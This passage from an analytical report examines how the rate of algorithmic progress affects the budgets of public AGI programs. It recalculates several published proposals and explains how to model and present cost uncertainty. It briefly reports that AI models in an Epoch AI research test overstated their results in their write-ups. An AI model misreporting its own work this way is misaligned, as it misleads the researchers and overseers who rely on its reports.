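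The two figures are close, but this is weak support for either. Cotra's depends on the assumption of equal weights, and people are poor judges of how much a tool speeds them up. The model is still useful to a public program because it estimates how much AI researchers could speed up research without more chips. In the model, a tenfold increase in labor makes research only about 3.2 times as fast if experiment compute stays the same. To make research ten times as fast, the program would also need ten times the experiment compute, and experiments already take most of its R&D compute.

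AI can reduce this problem by choosing better experiments. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured this skill on eight research tasks. The model under test decided what to try and drew conclusions from the results, while a fixed second model wrote the code. Twenty-four human experts attempted the same tasks, and the best human attempt on each was the standard. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 reached the experts' scores with 2.3 times less experiment compute (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). In Cotra's model, that would make research about 1.5 times as fast with the same chips and labor.

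Sherburn found that this compute multiplier has doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. But the final scores on the same tasks have doubled every 14.6 months throughout. Whether AI's skill at research is accelerating therefore depends on which measure is used.

### Evidence against a general speed-up

By contrast, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant acceleration of the company's AI research from start to finish, although AI was automating some parts of it. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more compute and organizational investment. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer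 or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

The following month, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, was a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) also links it to a faster launch schedule.

Both statements could be true. If ideas are getting harder to find, AI may be doing a lot of work that only keeps progress from slowing. More frequent releases can also divide the same yearly progress into smaller steps. For a budget, the October report is the better evidence because it compares the pace of progress over time, while a chief executive's interview gives no rate. But one company's steady trend does not rule out acceleration at another. Anthropic and Google may differ in how they use AI and how they measure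 it.

Tests of AI working alone also suggest that people still matter to AI research. Epoch AI gave models a research problem for which people had recently found a better training method, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that, among models that had never seen the paper describing this method, GPT-5.6 Sol did best, achieving 15% of the human method's gain after experiments that used thousands of dollars of computing. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but already knew of the human method, and still did not fully match it.

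Prime Intellect saw a similar pattern in a larger test without internet access. Some models chose and carried out experiments much better than others, but none produced a fundamentally new method. The successful techniques all resembled ones that researchers had already published.

Epoch AI's test covered only one human innovation, so the 15% could easily be different for another. The test also set a higher standard than acceleration requires, because a company can progress faster if AI implements and tests its researchers' ideas, even when the AI produces few good ideas itself. The results are therefore compatible with METR's, but they give reason to doubt that a program could replace its researchers with AI and keep the same rate of progress.

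### Why progress could slow

As improvements became harder to find, companies hired more researchers and bought more chips for experiments, which kept progress near its old rate and helped hide the diminishing returns. Neither the number of researchers nor the supply of chips can keep growing at the recent pace, and slower growth in chip supply limits both experiments and final training runs.

The returns parameter, *r*, measures how quickly returns diminish. Davidson describes a common way to estimate it, which is to divide the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of the inputs to AI research. If *r* = 1, each doubling of inputs doubles efficiency. The value matters most once AI does nearly all the research on a fixed stock of chips, because better algorithms then also increase the amount of research that AI can do. If *r* is above 1, each gain then takes less time than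 the one before, so *a* rises and computing in the later years of a budget costs less than it would at a constant rate. If *r* is below 1, progress slows, so *a* falls and those years cost more.

The five-year gain in efficiency varies greatly with *r*, even for values fairly close to 1. Suppose the first halving of the compute requirement takes 7.6 months, as at 3x a year, and AI then does all the research with the same chips. If *r* is 0.5, each halving takes twice as long as the last, and the five-year gain is about 9x, compared with 243x at a constant 3x a year. At 0.8 it is about 39x. At 1.25, each halving takes 13% less time than the last, and the formula gives infinite efficiency shortly before the end of year five. That is impossible in a real program, so anyone who assumes *r* is above 1 also has to assume a ceiling on efficiency.

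The same parameter gives a rate for a program in which people still do much of the research:

*a* = (yearly growth factor of research inputs)^*r*

If *r* = 1 and inputs grow 3x a year, *a* is 3. If input growth then slows to 1.5x a year, *a* drops to 1.5, which produces the slower path in the first table. The research effort still grows on that path, but more slowly.

Slower growth in the size of training runs would separately lower the rate of algorithmic progress, because some innovations save more compute in larger runs. Forethought's figures for the past, about 3.5x a year with growing runs and 1.9x at fixed compute, suggest that the rate could fall as much as it does in the slower path. Davidson points out that measurements made while runs were growing also inflate *r*, which makes self-sustaining acceleration look more likely than it is, though he thinks the error is small.

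The research may also be difficult to divide among many AI workers. Some experiments depend on the results of earlier ones, and workers who don't know what the others are doing repeat each other's mistakes. Cotra stresses that ten researchers do not get ten times as much valuable work done per hour as one. Her tenfold increase in labor therefore means each researcher working ten times as fast, which is worth much more than ten times as many researchers. If the useful work done by *N* workers grew only with the square root of *N*, a program would need 100 AI workers to do the work of one that was ten times as fast. Running each worker would also use computing that would otherwise be available for experiments.

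A limit on experiments could be stricter than Cotra's formula allows. The square roots in her formula mean that more labor can always make up for missing chips. But if every new method needs a fixed number of chip-hours to test, extra researchers add nothing once the chips are always in use. The speed of research then depends only on how much experiment compute the program has and how well it chooses its experiments.

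### When only the rival speeds up

A public program may not benefit if algorithmic progress accelerates. The leading companies do their research with models they have not released, and Anthropic redacted METR's report to avoid helping other developers.

Suppose a program and its rival both improve at 3x a year for two years. The rival then speeds up to 9x and the program stays at 3x. After five years, the program needs 27 times (3³) the rival's compute to match it. If the rival had spent $40bn on compute that year, matching it would cost the program about $1.1 trillion.

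If the program learned the rival's methods a year late, it would need much less compute than that. With the rival improving at 9x a year, the program would need nine times the rival's compute, up from three times before the speed-up. Cutting the delay from twelve months to six would bring the requirement back down to three times, which could help the program more than doubling its hardware budget would.

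## Published AGI program budgets recalculated at different rates

Researchers and policy writers have published AGI program budgets ranging from about €10bn a year to more than $200bn. Only one author discussed here states a rate of algorithmic progress, and he doesn't use it to calculate the cost. How much that omission matters depends mostly on how the budget was set. The recalculations below are illustrations that assume constant rates of 1.5x, 3x and 10x a year and add no hardware gains beyond those in the published budgets.

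### Sums taken from a share of the economy

The oldest of these budgets is in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, where Levin and Maas (2020) asked how a state could tell that AGI was within reach of a crash program. They noted that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program each took about 0.4% of US GDP at their peak. In 2020 that share was about $80bn a year. They had in mind a program lasting between 3.5 years, like the Manhattan Project, and 8 years, like Apollo. The total would be $280bn to $640bn if spending stayed at its peak throughout.

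The annual rate of algorithmic progress doesn't change this sum, because the sum isn't based on an estimate of the computing required. The rate does change how much the money buys. After 3.5 years, a dollar of computing would do as much as $4 did at the start if algorithms improved 1.5x a year, $47 at 3x, and about $3,200 at 10x.

Levin and Maas doubted that progress toward AGI would be this smooth. In their view, money helps only after researchers have made the main theoretical discoveries and split the remaining work into problems that many people can tackle at once. They write that the United States could have spent 40% of its economy on nuclear physics in 1932 and probably still not have had a bomb by 1935. They also describe a case in which one last discovery, almost free to apply, makes AGI possible with existing systems. The compute requirement would then fall by a huge factor all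 at once. An annual rate of progress can't represent such a drop, and a large budget would do little to bring it about.

The second yardstick was that a Manhattan-scale program should have 10 to 100 times the resources of existing AI projects. In 2020, $80bn a year easily met that standard. OpenAI has since committed about $50bn to compute for 2026, so ten times an existing project would now be around $500bn a year, or about four times 0.4% of today's economy.

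Berg and Ho used the same two precedents in July 2025, when the Manhattan Project's share was worth about $122bn a year. Their Apollo figure of $244bn is twice as large because it includes all of NASA's funding.

They went further than Levin and Maas by working out what the larger sum could buy. Their imaginary project spends $244bn a year for three years and then uses all its chips for a single training run of 100 days:

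training compute = hardware spending × FLOP per second per dollar × seconds × utilization

If hardware takes 80% of the money, chips improve by 1.3x a year, and utilization is 40%, the result is 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. A second estimate, based on Nvidia's projected sales to American customers, gives about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The headline figure of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027 is between these two estimates and is roughly 10,000 times the training compute of GPT-4.

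Putting every chip into one run is more realistic than it sounds. If the project buys each year's chips at the start of that year, the 100-day run uses only about 15% of the computing the chips could do by the end of 2027. That leaves the rest for experiments, a split close to how AI companies divide their R&D compute.

The calculation includes better chips but not better algorithms, although about 4.75 years separate GPT-4's release from the end of 2027.

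| Annual rate (*a*) | Gain from algorithms since GPT-4 | Effective compute, relative to GPT-4 | Yearly budget for the same result as 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP with mid-2025 methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | 6.9x | 70,000x | $89bn |
| 3x | 185x | 1.8 million x | $16bn |
| 10x | 56,000x | 560 million x | $0.8bn |

*Illustration based on Berg and Ho's figures. The last column counts 2.5 years of progress, from July 2025 to the end of 2027.*

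The highest figure for effective compute is about 8,000 times the lowest. By comparison, raising the hardware gain from 1.3x to 1.49x a year would enlarge the run by 18%.

In the last column, the project has a fixed target. At 10x a year, it could match the planned result with about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, only 1.6 times what xAI was thought to have used for Grok 3, the largest run at the time. That would not require an Apollo-scale program. At 1.5x, the project would cost $89bn a year, more than the Levin and Maas budget.

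Faster algorithmic progress would also shorten the project's lead. Berg and Ho estimate that the project would put training compute about two years ahead of the trend. If the trend is 4x a year, the project would have 16 times the compute of a rival on the trend. But the rival's algorithms would keep improving, so its effective compute would grow by a factor of 4 × *a* each year. If its algorithms were as good as the project's, the rival would reach the project's 2027 level in about 1.5 years at *a* = 1.5, 1.1 years at *a* = 3, and nine months at *a* = 10.

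### A stated rate that does not set the cost

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, put algorithmic progress at about half an order of magnitude, or 3.2x, a year in *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He based this on nine years of image recognition data and on Epoch AI's work on language models. For the four years after GPT-4, he expected a total gain of between 10x and 1,000x, or 1.8x to 5.6x a year, with 100x as his best guess for the total.

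The 3.2x rate covers only pretraining. Aschenbrenner counts gains from post-training, tools and longer reasoning separately, which he calls "unhobbling", and doesn't convert them into a yearly factor. He thinks they are roughly as large as the pretraining gains, so his overall rate would be well above 3.2x.

He adds growth in physical compute to the gain from algorithms. He thought a 100-fold increase by the end of 2027 was very likely and a 1,000-fold increase plausible. His best guess for effective compute is 100,000 times GPT-4's. If algorithms contribute 100x, physical compute must contribute 1,000x, so his central forecast already assumes the larger, less certain increase.

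The costs are in a later chapter, *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*. Aschenbrenner starts with the cluster that trained GPT-4, which he values at about $500m, and extends the trend in the size of the largest clusters. A cluster with 10 times as much compute costs billions of dollars in 2024, one with 1,000 times as much costs hundreds of billions in 2028, and one with 10,000 times as much costs over $1 trillion in 2030. He assumes that chip performance per dollar improves by about 35% a year. The rate of algorithmic progress doesn't affect these prices, but it determines how large a cluster a program needs.

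Suppose AGI requires the 100,000-fold increase in effective compute that he expected by the end of 2027. He thought AGI was plausible at that level but did not claim to know how much it would require.

| Annual rate (*a*) | Gain from algorithms over four years | Physical compute needed, relative to GPT-4 | Nearest cluster on Aschenbrenner's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | 5x | 20,000x | Larger than the $1 trillion cluster of 2030 |
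| 3x | 81x | 1,200x | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| 10x | 10,000x | 10x | Billions of dollars |

*Illustration. The prices are rough, because each cluster on the list belongs to a different year.*

At 1.5x, the program needs a larger cluster by 2027 than any he expected before 2030. At 10x, a cluster of the size he assigned to 2024 would be enough. His conclusion that AGI would probably take a cluster of about $100bn or less therefore depends heavily on the rate being near 3x.

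In *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner predicts that the American government will take charge of AGI development by 2027 or 2028 and that Congress will spend "trillions" on chips and power. He gives no breakdown, so the figure cannot be recalculated. If AGI needs only a $100bn cluster, though, most of that money must be for something else. He suggests that a trillion-dollar cluster might train and run superintelligence (AI much more capable than people) or serve as a reserve in case AGI proves harder than expected.

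### Sums based on what rivals are building

Two European proposals start from a list of hardware. The earlier one, *CERN for AI* (Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, 2024), was published by the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels. It proposed a public institute modeled on the European physics laboratory, at a cost of €30bn to €35bn over three years. The institute's infrastructure was meant to be competitive with the leading companies' by 2026, which the paper estimated would take about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 units, each containing two AI chips.

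| Item | Cost | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| GB200 units | €13bn | €65,000 each |
| Connections between chips | €5bn | Markups of 28% within racks and 15% between them |
| Buildings, cooling and other infrastructure | €6.5bn | €14m per megawatt, for 470 megawatts |
| Staff | €4.5bn | 3,000 people at €500,000 a year |
| Electricity | €1.5bn | €0.07 per kilowatt-hour |
| Other operations | €1bn | Maintenance and administration |
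| **Total** | **€31.5bn** | |

Recalculating from the published assumptions gives about €0.6bn more for the connections and about €0.6bn less for electricity than the published budget, so the two errors cancel out.

Juijn and colleagues' budget includes no rate of algorithmic progress, although they reprinted Epoch AI's chart of the 22,000-fold gain since 2014. They also wrote that progress seemed to be accelerating, citing GPT-4o mini, which was 100 to 200 times cheaper to use than the original GPT-4. They may have left out a rate partly because they wanted the chips for more than training one model. They expected a large cluster to attract researchers and support several lines of research at once. Better algorithms would make each experiment cheaper, but they would not make a small cluster more attractive to a researcher choosing between the institute and OpenAI.

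The institute's research plan also makes *a* harder to estimate. Juijn and colleagues proposed that the institute spread its money over neglected approaches, such as systems that engineers can prove to be safe, instead of competing with American companies using the same methods. Every published value of *a* comes from mainstream models, and there is no good reason to expect a new approach to improve at the same rate. It could improve faster because nobody has optimized it yet, or it could hardly improve at all.

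A detailed plan, *Building CERN for AI*, followed early in 2025, shortly after the Chinese company DeepSeek had attracted wide attention by building a strong model with relatively few resources. Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025) cite DeepSeek as evidence that the richest developer won't necessarily win, but they keep the sum at €30bn to €35bn, about €25bn of it for data centers. They warn that the money covers only the first three years. AI chips last about four years on average, so the institute would soon have to buy more.

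The second proposal is far larger. *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) estimates that a joint project by "middle powers", such as the European Union, Canada and Australia, would cost about $500bn over four years. The project would aim to match the best American models, in case the United States cuts off access to them. Leicht doubts that governments will ever pay for it.

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Chips and data centers | $275–300bn |
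| Payments and subsidies to keep political support | $80bn |
| Staff | $65bn |
| Buying existing AI companies | $25bn |
| Rented computing until the data centers open | $25bn |
| Power plants and grid | $10bn |
| Electricity | $3bn |
| Access to foreign AI agents | $3bn |

The budget lines add up to $486bn to $511bn. Leicht says his hardware figures could be off by a lot, though he is fairly confident of the order of magnitude. Some of the staff figures are also imprecise. For example, he budgets $10bn for 150 senior researchers at $5m to $8m a year, but they would cost less than $5bn over four years.

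He based the hardware budget on the plans of a major American competitor. His best guess is that the project needs about as much computing power as that developer has already scheduled, or about 3 million Nvidia Blackwell chips. The project would serve fewer customers than that developer but might run more experiments.

### What cheaper computing would save

If these budgets were for a fixed capability, better algorithms would reduce them considerably. The next table assumes that each program's target is the capability its hardware could have produced with the methods available when the proposal was written, and that the program buys the hardware two years later. Juijn and colleagues set their target for 2026, and Leicht thinks his project could release a frontier model within about two years of starting.

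| Annual rate (*a*) | CERN for AI: hardware and buildings | CERN for AI: total | Leicht: chips and data centers | Leicht: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | €24.5bn | €31.5bn | $288bn | $499bn |
| 1.5x | €10.9bn | €17.9bn | $128bn | $339bn |
| 3x | €2.7bn | €9.7bn | $32bn | $243bn |
| 10x | €0.2bn | €7.2bn | $3bn | $214bn |

*Illustration: two years of progress, all other lines unchanged. Leicht's figures use the middle of his range.*

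Leicht's hardware cost differs 44-fold between the lowest and highest rates of algorithmic progress, but his total budget differs only 1.6-fold. The compute-share limit explains this, because about 42% of his budget goes to things other than chips and data centers. The institute budgets 22% for those things, so its total differs 2.5-fold.

If Leicht's chips and data centers cost a tenth as much, the total would still be about $230bn to $250bn. Algorithmic progress of 1.5x a year would take 5.7 years to produce that saving by itself, which is longer than the whole project. If rented computing, electricity and grid costs also fell tenfold, the total would be about $205bn. Some of the $80bn for political support might shrink too, since it includes electricity subsidies and payments to the regions that host data centers, but most of it would not, because it also pays for things like compensating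 people who lose out from AI.

These savings depend on a fixed target, which neither proposal has. Both hardware lists are based on what American companies were building, and the assumed rate has little effect on the budget of a program that aims to match those companies, because they benefit from the same algorithmic progress.

The two proposals show how quickly the hardware needed for parity can grow. In 2024, Juijn and colleagues thought 400,000 chips would make Europe competitive. Less than two years later, Leicht thought it would take 3 million. If algorithmic progress were 3x a year, the computing needed for any fixed capability would have fallen almost ninefold over that time, but the number of chips in the plan rose 7.5-fold. The comparison is loose because Leicht's plan is more ambitious and covers four years instead of three. Still, a government that had reduced the 2024 budget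 because it expected fast algorithmic progress should have increased it instead.

Leicht rejects two cheaper alternatives. The first is to match the low training costs that some Chinese companies have reported. He says that those figures cover only the final run, and that the project also needs computing for experiments, much more extensive post-training, and the AI agents that would do much of its programming.

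The same problem affects *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site. It argues that these countries can still afford to pool their resources because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, rising to several billion within a few years. It gives no total for a program, and a total based only on the final training run would be the most sensitive of all to the assumed rate of algorithmic progress.

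The second alternative is to stay some distance behind the leader. With algorithmic progress at 3x a year, matching the leader's year-old models takes about a fifteenth of its compute, which would cut Leicht's hardware budget from $288bn to about $19bn. He objects that a follower depends on seeing what the leader has built. If the United States restricts access to its best models, others can neither distill them nor learn much from them. If it doesn't, governments can buy the models and have little need for a program.

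Leicht's argument is persuasive for a government that worries only about losing access. It is weaker for one that also wants secure models for sensitive work or some bargaining power, and he accepts that followers are useful for both. Such a government could plan on a much smaller budget, which would then depend heavily on the catch-up rate.

### Paying to keep up with the rival's rate

A parity budget can leave out the rate of algorithmic progress only if the program's algorithms improve as fast as the rival's. Part of Leicht's staff budget is meant to pay for this. He wants most of the engineers to come from leading American companies because they would bring those companies' methods with them, and he sets aside at least $10bn to replace the shares they would give up by leaving. He expects new hires to bring fewer methods as companies share less internally. The $3bn for foreign AI agents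 has a similar purpose, since the project's researchers would otherwise work more slowly than their rivals until they had built their own agents.

These budget lines are small compared with the cost of slower algorithmic progress. If the American companies' algorithms improve at 3x a year and the project's at 2.5x, the project would need 2.1 times as much hardware to match them after four years. The hardware budget would grow from $288bn to about $596bn, and the total to about $807bn. The extra $309bn is almost five times the staff budget.

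### The price of waiting

Leicht told 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, that $500bn was the price only if work began immediately, and that six months of delay would add at least $100bn. By that rule, a project approved in December 2026 would cost about $600bn. He said that by the time governments had agreed to $600bn, the price would be more like $1 trillion.

His reasons were that chips would be harder to buy, American companies would be further ahead and less willing to sell access to their agents, and the American government would be more likely to retaliate. These are judgments, and he gave no calculation for the $100bn.

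Delay has the opposite effect when the target is a fixed capability. Waiting six months would save about $53bn on hardware if algorithms improve 1.5x a year, $121bn at 3x and $197bn at 10x. A finance ministry and a project director could therefore agree on all prices and rates of progress but disagree about whether waiting saves money, because one is budgeting for a fixed capability and the other for parity.

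### Which budgets depend on the rate

| Proposal | Basis of the sum | Rate in the budget | Effect of assuming 10x instead of 1.5x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levin and Maas, 2020 | Share of the economy | None | Same sum, but a dollar of computing does about 770 times as much after 3.5 years |
| Juijn and colleagues, 2024 | Rivals' hardware | None | Same sum for parity; €7bn instead of €18bn for a fixed capability |
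| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Trend in cluster size | 3.2x, but not used for costs | About 2,000 times less physical compute for the same target |
| Berg and Ho, 2025 | Share of the economy | None | Same sum, but about 8,000 times the effective compute |
| Leicht, 2026 | A rival's hardware, plus other costs | None | Same sum for parity; $214bn instead of $339bn for a fixed capability |

*Illustration, using the periods given above.*

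A budget based on a share of the economy or on a rival's hardware barely depends on the algorithmic rate, which makes it look more certain than it is. Berg and Ho's $244bn a year precisely matches the share of the economy that America once spent on NASA, but whether it would be enough for AGI, or far too much, depends on the rate and on a compute requirement that nobody knows. For Leicht's project, the rival's future spending and the gap between the two sides' rates of algorithmic progress matter much more than the rate they share.

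A budget would be most sensitive to the assumed rate of algorithmic progress if it started with a defined capability, estimated the compute that capability takes today, and divided by the expected gains. None of these budgets does this. Aschenbrenner's comes closest, and changing his assumed rate moves the cost of the required cluster from billions of dollars to more than a trillion.

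## Calculating and presenting the error bars

Algorithmic progress of 3x a year cuts the compute requirement 243-fold in five years, but the true rate is uncertain. Suppose a planner's median estimate is 3x, with an 80% interval of 2x to 4.5x. This interval is illustrative and narrower than most published ones.

The low end is 3 divided by 1.5, and the high end is 3 multiplied by 1.5. An interval with this symmetry fits a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the rate follows a bell curve. The standard deviation of that curve is

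*s* = ln 1.5 ÷ 1.28 = 0.316

where 1.28 is the number of standard deviations between the middle of a bell curve and its 90th percentile.

### Persistent errors and yearly luck

The error bars on the five-year gain depend on whether the error in the rate is the same every year. If the true rate is some fixed number that the planner doesn't know, every year is wrong in the same direction and the errors add up. The gain then has an 80% interval of 2⁵ to 4.5⁵, or 32x to 1,845x. If each year instead brings a fresh, unrelated draw from the distribution, good years partly cancel bad ones, and the interval is only 98x to 602x. The spread of the logarithm of the gain after *t* years is

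one unknown rate: *t* × *s*

independent years: √*t* × *s*

Over five years these come to 1.58 and 0.71.

When the long-run rate of algorithmic progress is unknown, it makes sense to model it as a single uncertain rate that applies to every year. Researchers disagree about how much of past improvement came from compute, and whoever is wrong about that this year will be wrong next year too. Drawing a separate rate for each year suits a planner who knows the long-run average but not which year will bring the next big idea. The published intervals mostly reflect uncertainty about the long-run rate, so a planner who uses them to draw each year's rate independently gets a range that is far too narrow.

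Cost estimators usually run a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value for every uncertain input, calculates the total cost, and repeats this thousands of times. They can easily treat the yearly rates of algorithmic progress as independent by accident, if each year's column in the spreadsheet draws its own rate. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, warns about the same error between parts of a project. GAO's *Cost Estimating and Assessment Guide* says that "correlation should never be ignored", because ignoring it makes the range of costs too narrow. The guide mentions a default correlation of 0.3 for cases where estimators have no data.

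The table applies three correlations to the earlier example, a training run that would need $1 trillion of hardware today but that the program carries out in year five.

| Correlation between years | 80% interval for the gain | Median cost | Cost at 80% confidence | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 98x–602x | $1.1bn | $2.0bn | $1.4bn |
| 0.3 | 63x–932x | $1.1bn | $2.7bn | $1.9bn |
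| 1 (one unknown rate) | 32x–1,845x | $1.1bn | $4.2bn | $3.9bn |

*Illustration: a = 3 with an 80% interval of 2x to 4.5x, h = 1.3.*

The default correlation of 0.3 is meant for things like an airframe and its engines, and is too low for consecutive years of one badly measured rate. A planner who assumes the years are independent and budgets at 90% confidence would set aside $2.7bn. If the rate is the same unknown number every year, that sum has only a 72% chance of being enough.

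Real technologies show both kinds of error. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, took price histories for 53 improving technologies, from transistors to beer, and repeatedly forecast each one's later prices from its earlier ones. The size of the errors roughly followed a simple formula. If the forecast uses the last *m* yearly price changes, which take *m* + 1 years of prices, the squared error after *t* years grows in proportion to

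*t* + *t*² ÷ *m*

The first term is the accumulated random variation from year to year, and the second is the error from misestimating the average rate. For a product with eleven years of price data, random variation causes more of the error until year ten of the forecast.

The formula supports the narrower interval only if past prices are known. Nobody has a reliable yearly record of algorithmic progress, and the dispute is about how fast past progress was, so more years of the same data would not settle it.

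Farmer and Lafond also found that technologies that improve faster do so more erratically. Extending their two fitted lines to a technology that improves 3x a year gives a yearly spread of 0.54 or 0.85, compared with the 0.32 used here. This goes beyond their data, since the fastest technology they studied, DNA sequencing, improved about 2.3x a year. Combining a yearly spread of 0.54 with the uncertainty about the rate would widen the five-year interval to between 19x and about 3,100x.

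### Expected cost and median cost

The program has an even chance of staying under its median cost. Its expected cost is the average of all possible costs, weighted by probability. The two are close for an ordinary project but far apart for this one.

Suppose the rate is either 2x or 4.5x, with equal probability. The run then costs $8.4bn or $146m, which averages to $4.3bn, nearly four times the $1.1bn it would cost at 3x. Fast progress can save at most $1.1bn compared with the middle case, while slow progress can add many times that. With the full lognormal distribution,

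expected cost = median cost × e^(spread² ÷ 2)

At a spread of 1.58, the multiplier is about 3.5, so the expected cost is $3.9bn. The slowest tenth of outcomes accounts for 62% of it. If the rates in different years were independent, the multiplier would be only 1.3. With one unknown rate for the whole program and ten years instead of five, the multiplier is about 150.

A treasury that budgets $1.1bn therefore has a 50% chance of an overrun, and when there is one, the total cost averages $7.3bn. The treasury can pay the difference or wait for prices to fall. At 2x a year, the slow end of the interval, waiting until $1.1bn is enough would delay the program by about two years. That delay may be acceptable if the goal is a fixed capability, but not if the goal is parity.

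Official guidance can make this worse. HM Treasury's *The Green Book (2026)*, the British finance ministry's rules for appraising public spending, defines a central estimate as the most likely value. In a distribution this lopsided, the most likely dollar figure is about $91m, and a budget of that size has a 6% chance of being enough. The guidance also allows an expected value as the central estimate, which is much safer here.

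One weakness of the expected cost is that it includes outcomes so expensive that no government would pay for them. Farmer and Lafond forecast median costs instead, partly because uncertainty about the rate makes the expected cost grow without limit as the horizon lengthens. A planner should report both the median and the expected cost, and say what the government would do if the actual cost were several times the median.

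The interval may also be too narrow. GAO's *Cost Risk Analysis Data and Methods* reports that the ranges experts give cover only 60% to 85% of possible outcomes. One of GAO's remedies is to treat an expert's minimum and maximum as the 15th and 85th percentiles. If the planner's 2x and 4.5x were those percentiles, the 80% interval for the five-year gain would widen to between 20x and about 3,000x, and the expected cost would rise to 6.8 times the median.

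### When the interval is very wide

Anson Ho's judgment for all training compute was 10x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. The interval is also symmetric in ratios, so the same steps apply.

| Annual rate (*a*) | Five-year gain | Hardware cost in year five | Years until $50bn is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 32x | $8.4bn | 3.1 |
| 10x | 100,000x | $2.7m | 1.2 |
| 50x | 310 million x | $860 | 0.7 |

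*Illustration: $1 trillion of hardware today, h = 1.3, one unknown rate.*

A cost estimate that runs from $860 to $8.4bn is too wide to budget from. The expected cost doesn't help either, because the formula puts it at about $980 trillion, roughly a thousand times what the run would cost today. It is this high because such a wide lognormal distribution gives a 3% chance to rates below 1x, at which methods would get worse every year. Developers can always go back to an older method, so the planner should set a floor of 1x on the rate. The expected cost then drops to $13bn, about 5,000 times the median. Two-thirds of that comes from the assumed 3% chance of no progress at all, an extreme case that no study has measured.

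The dates in the last column are much more useful. They differ by a factor of about four, and all of them fall within a five-year program. The planner can tell ministers that $50bn will probably be enough within about three years if the starting figure is right. The early dates leave out the time needed to build a data center.

A few named scenarios also work well if each comes with a decision. For example, the program needs its large data center if progress runs at 2x, but at 10x it should keep the site small and spend more on researchers. The government can then commit to what both scenarios require and put off the rest. HM Treasury recommends a similar method, real options analysis, for projects that are very uncertain or hard to reverse. It also warns that putting probabilities on the scenarios can make the analysis look more accurate than it is.

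### Disagreement about what the rate measures

The published estimates differ partly because they measure different things. No interval around their average can show this, because an interval describes uncertainty about a single number.

Averaging the rates for frontier progress and catch-up gives the wrong figure for both. The geometric mean of 3x a year for frontier progress and Scher's median of 16x a year for catch-up is 6.9x, which would give a five-year gain of about 16,000x. A program trying to reach a new capability would get 243x, so it would have planned on 66 times the gain it got. A program matching an existing model would get about 1,000,000x, or 66 times the gain it planned on.

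With the usual formula, the error of an average shrinks as studies are added, even when they measure different quantities, which makes that mismatch harder to see. The formula also assumes that the studies' errors are unrelated, which can be badly wrong for forecasts of other technologies. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared two standard rules, one predicting that costs fall steadily with time and the other that they fall with cumulative production. When one rule forecast too high or too low, the other usually missed in the same direction and by a similar amount, so averaging the two would have removed little of the error.

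A planner can settle most of the disagreement without statistics. Which training stages to count is an accounting decision, because the rate has to cover the same stages as the costs in the budget. Whether to use a rate measured while training runs were growing depends on the program's plans for its compute. The choice between catch-up and frontier progress depends on whether another developer reaches the target first. That event has a probability, so it belongs in a decision tree with a separate cost on each branch.

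Some estimates can't be put on the same scale. Epoch AI sees no clean way to compare the older estimates with Gundlach and colleagues' study of scale-dependent innovations. The planner should show such results in separate rows and not average them.

### How much compute AGI needs

The calculations so far treat the invented $1 trillion as known, but any real figure would be very uncertain.

The compute requirement and the rate of algorithmic progress can also be hard to separate in a forecast. A forecast with a reasonable requirement can still be wrong by many years because of the rate. According to Epoch AI, Cotra's "bioanchors" model originally gave a median date for AGI of around 2050. The blogger Scott Alexander argued that this was probably more than a decade too late because Cotra had underestimated algorithmic progress.

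Suppose the requirement has an 80% interval from a tenth to ten times the central figure. If its error is unrelated to the error in the rate, the two combine like the sides of a right triangle. In orders of magnitude, the rate contributes 0.88 in each direction after five years and the requirement contributes 1, so together they give

√(0.88² + 1²) = 1.33

or a factor of about 21 each way. The cost in year five then has an 80% interval of $52m to $24bn.

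The uncertainty from the requirement stays the same however long the program lasts, while the uncertainty from the rate grows every year. With these intervals, the rate contributes more after 5.7 years. A five-year program would therefore gain slightly more from better evidence on the requirement, and a ten-year program much more from better evidence on the rate.

### Ways to present the result

A scenario table is the easiest format to read. HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) shows how to make one, using a project whose equipment costs 20% more than expected in a "bad" scenario and 40% more in the "worst" one. Those steps are far too small for an AGI program, where algorithmic progress of 2.8x a year instead of 3x raises the cost by 40% in five years. The table also gives no probabilities, so readers may assume the middle row is the forecast and the outer rows are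 unlikely.

A fan chart shows how the uncertainty grows by plotting the median cost against time, with shaded bands for the 50% and 80% intervals. The cost axis needs to be logarithmic, because on a linear axis running up to $1 trillion, the whole 80% band in year five would take up less than 1% of the height. On a logarithmic axis, a rate that is unknown but constant gives a fan with straight edges, while a rate that varies independently each year gives a narrower fan whose edges curve inward. If the requirement is uncertain too, the fan is already wide at the start. A reader can look up the chart at a given year to find the range of costs, or across it at a given budget to find the range of dates.

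To show which input matters most, estimators use a tornado chart, a set of horizontal bars with the longest on top. Each bar shows how much the estimate changes when one input varies and the others stay at their central values.

| Input | Range | Cost in year five | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
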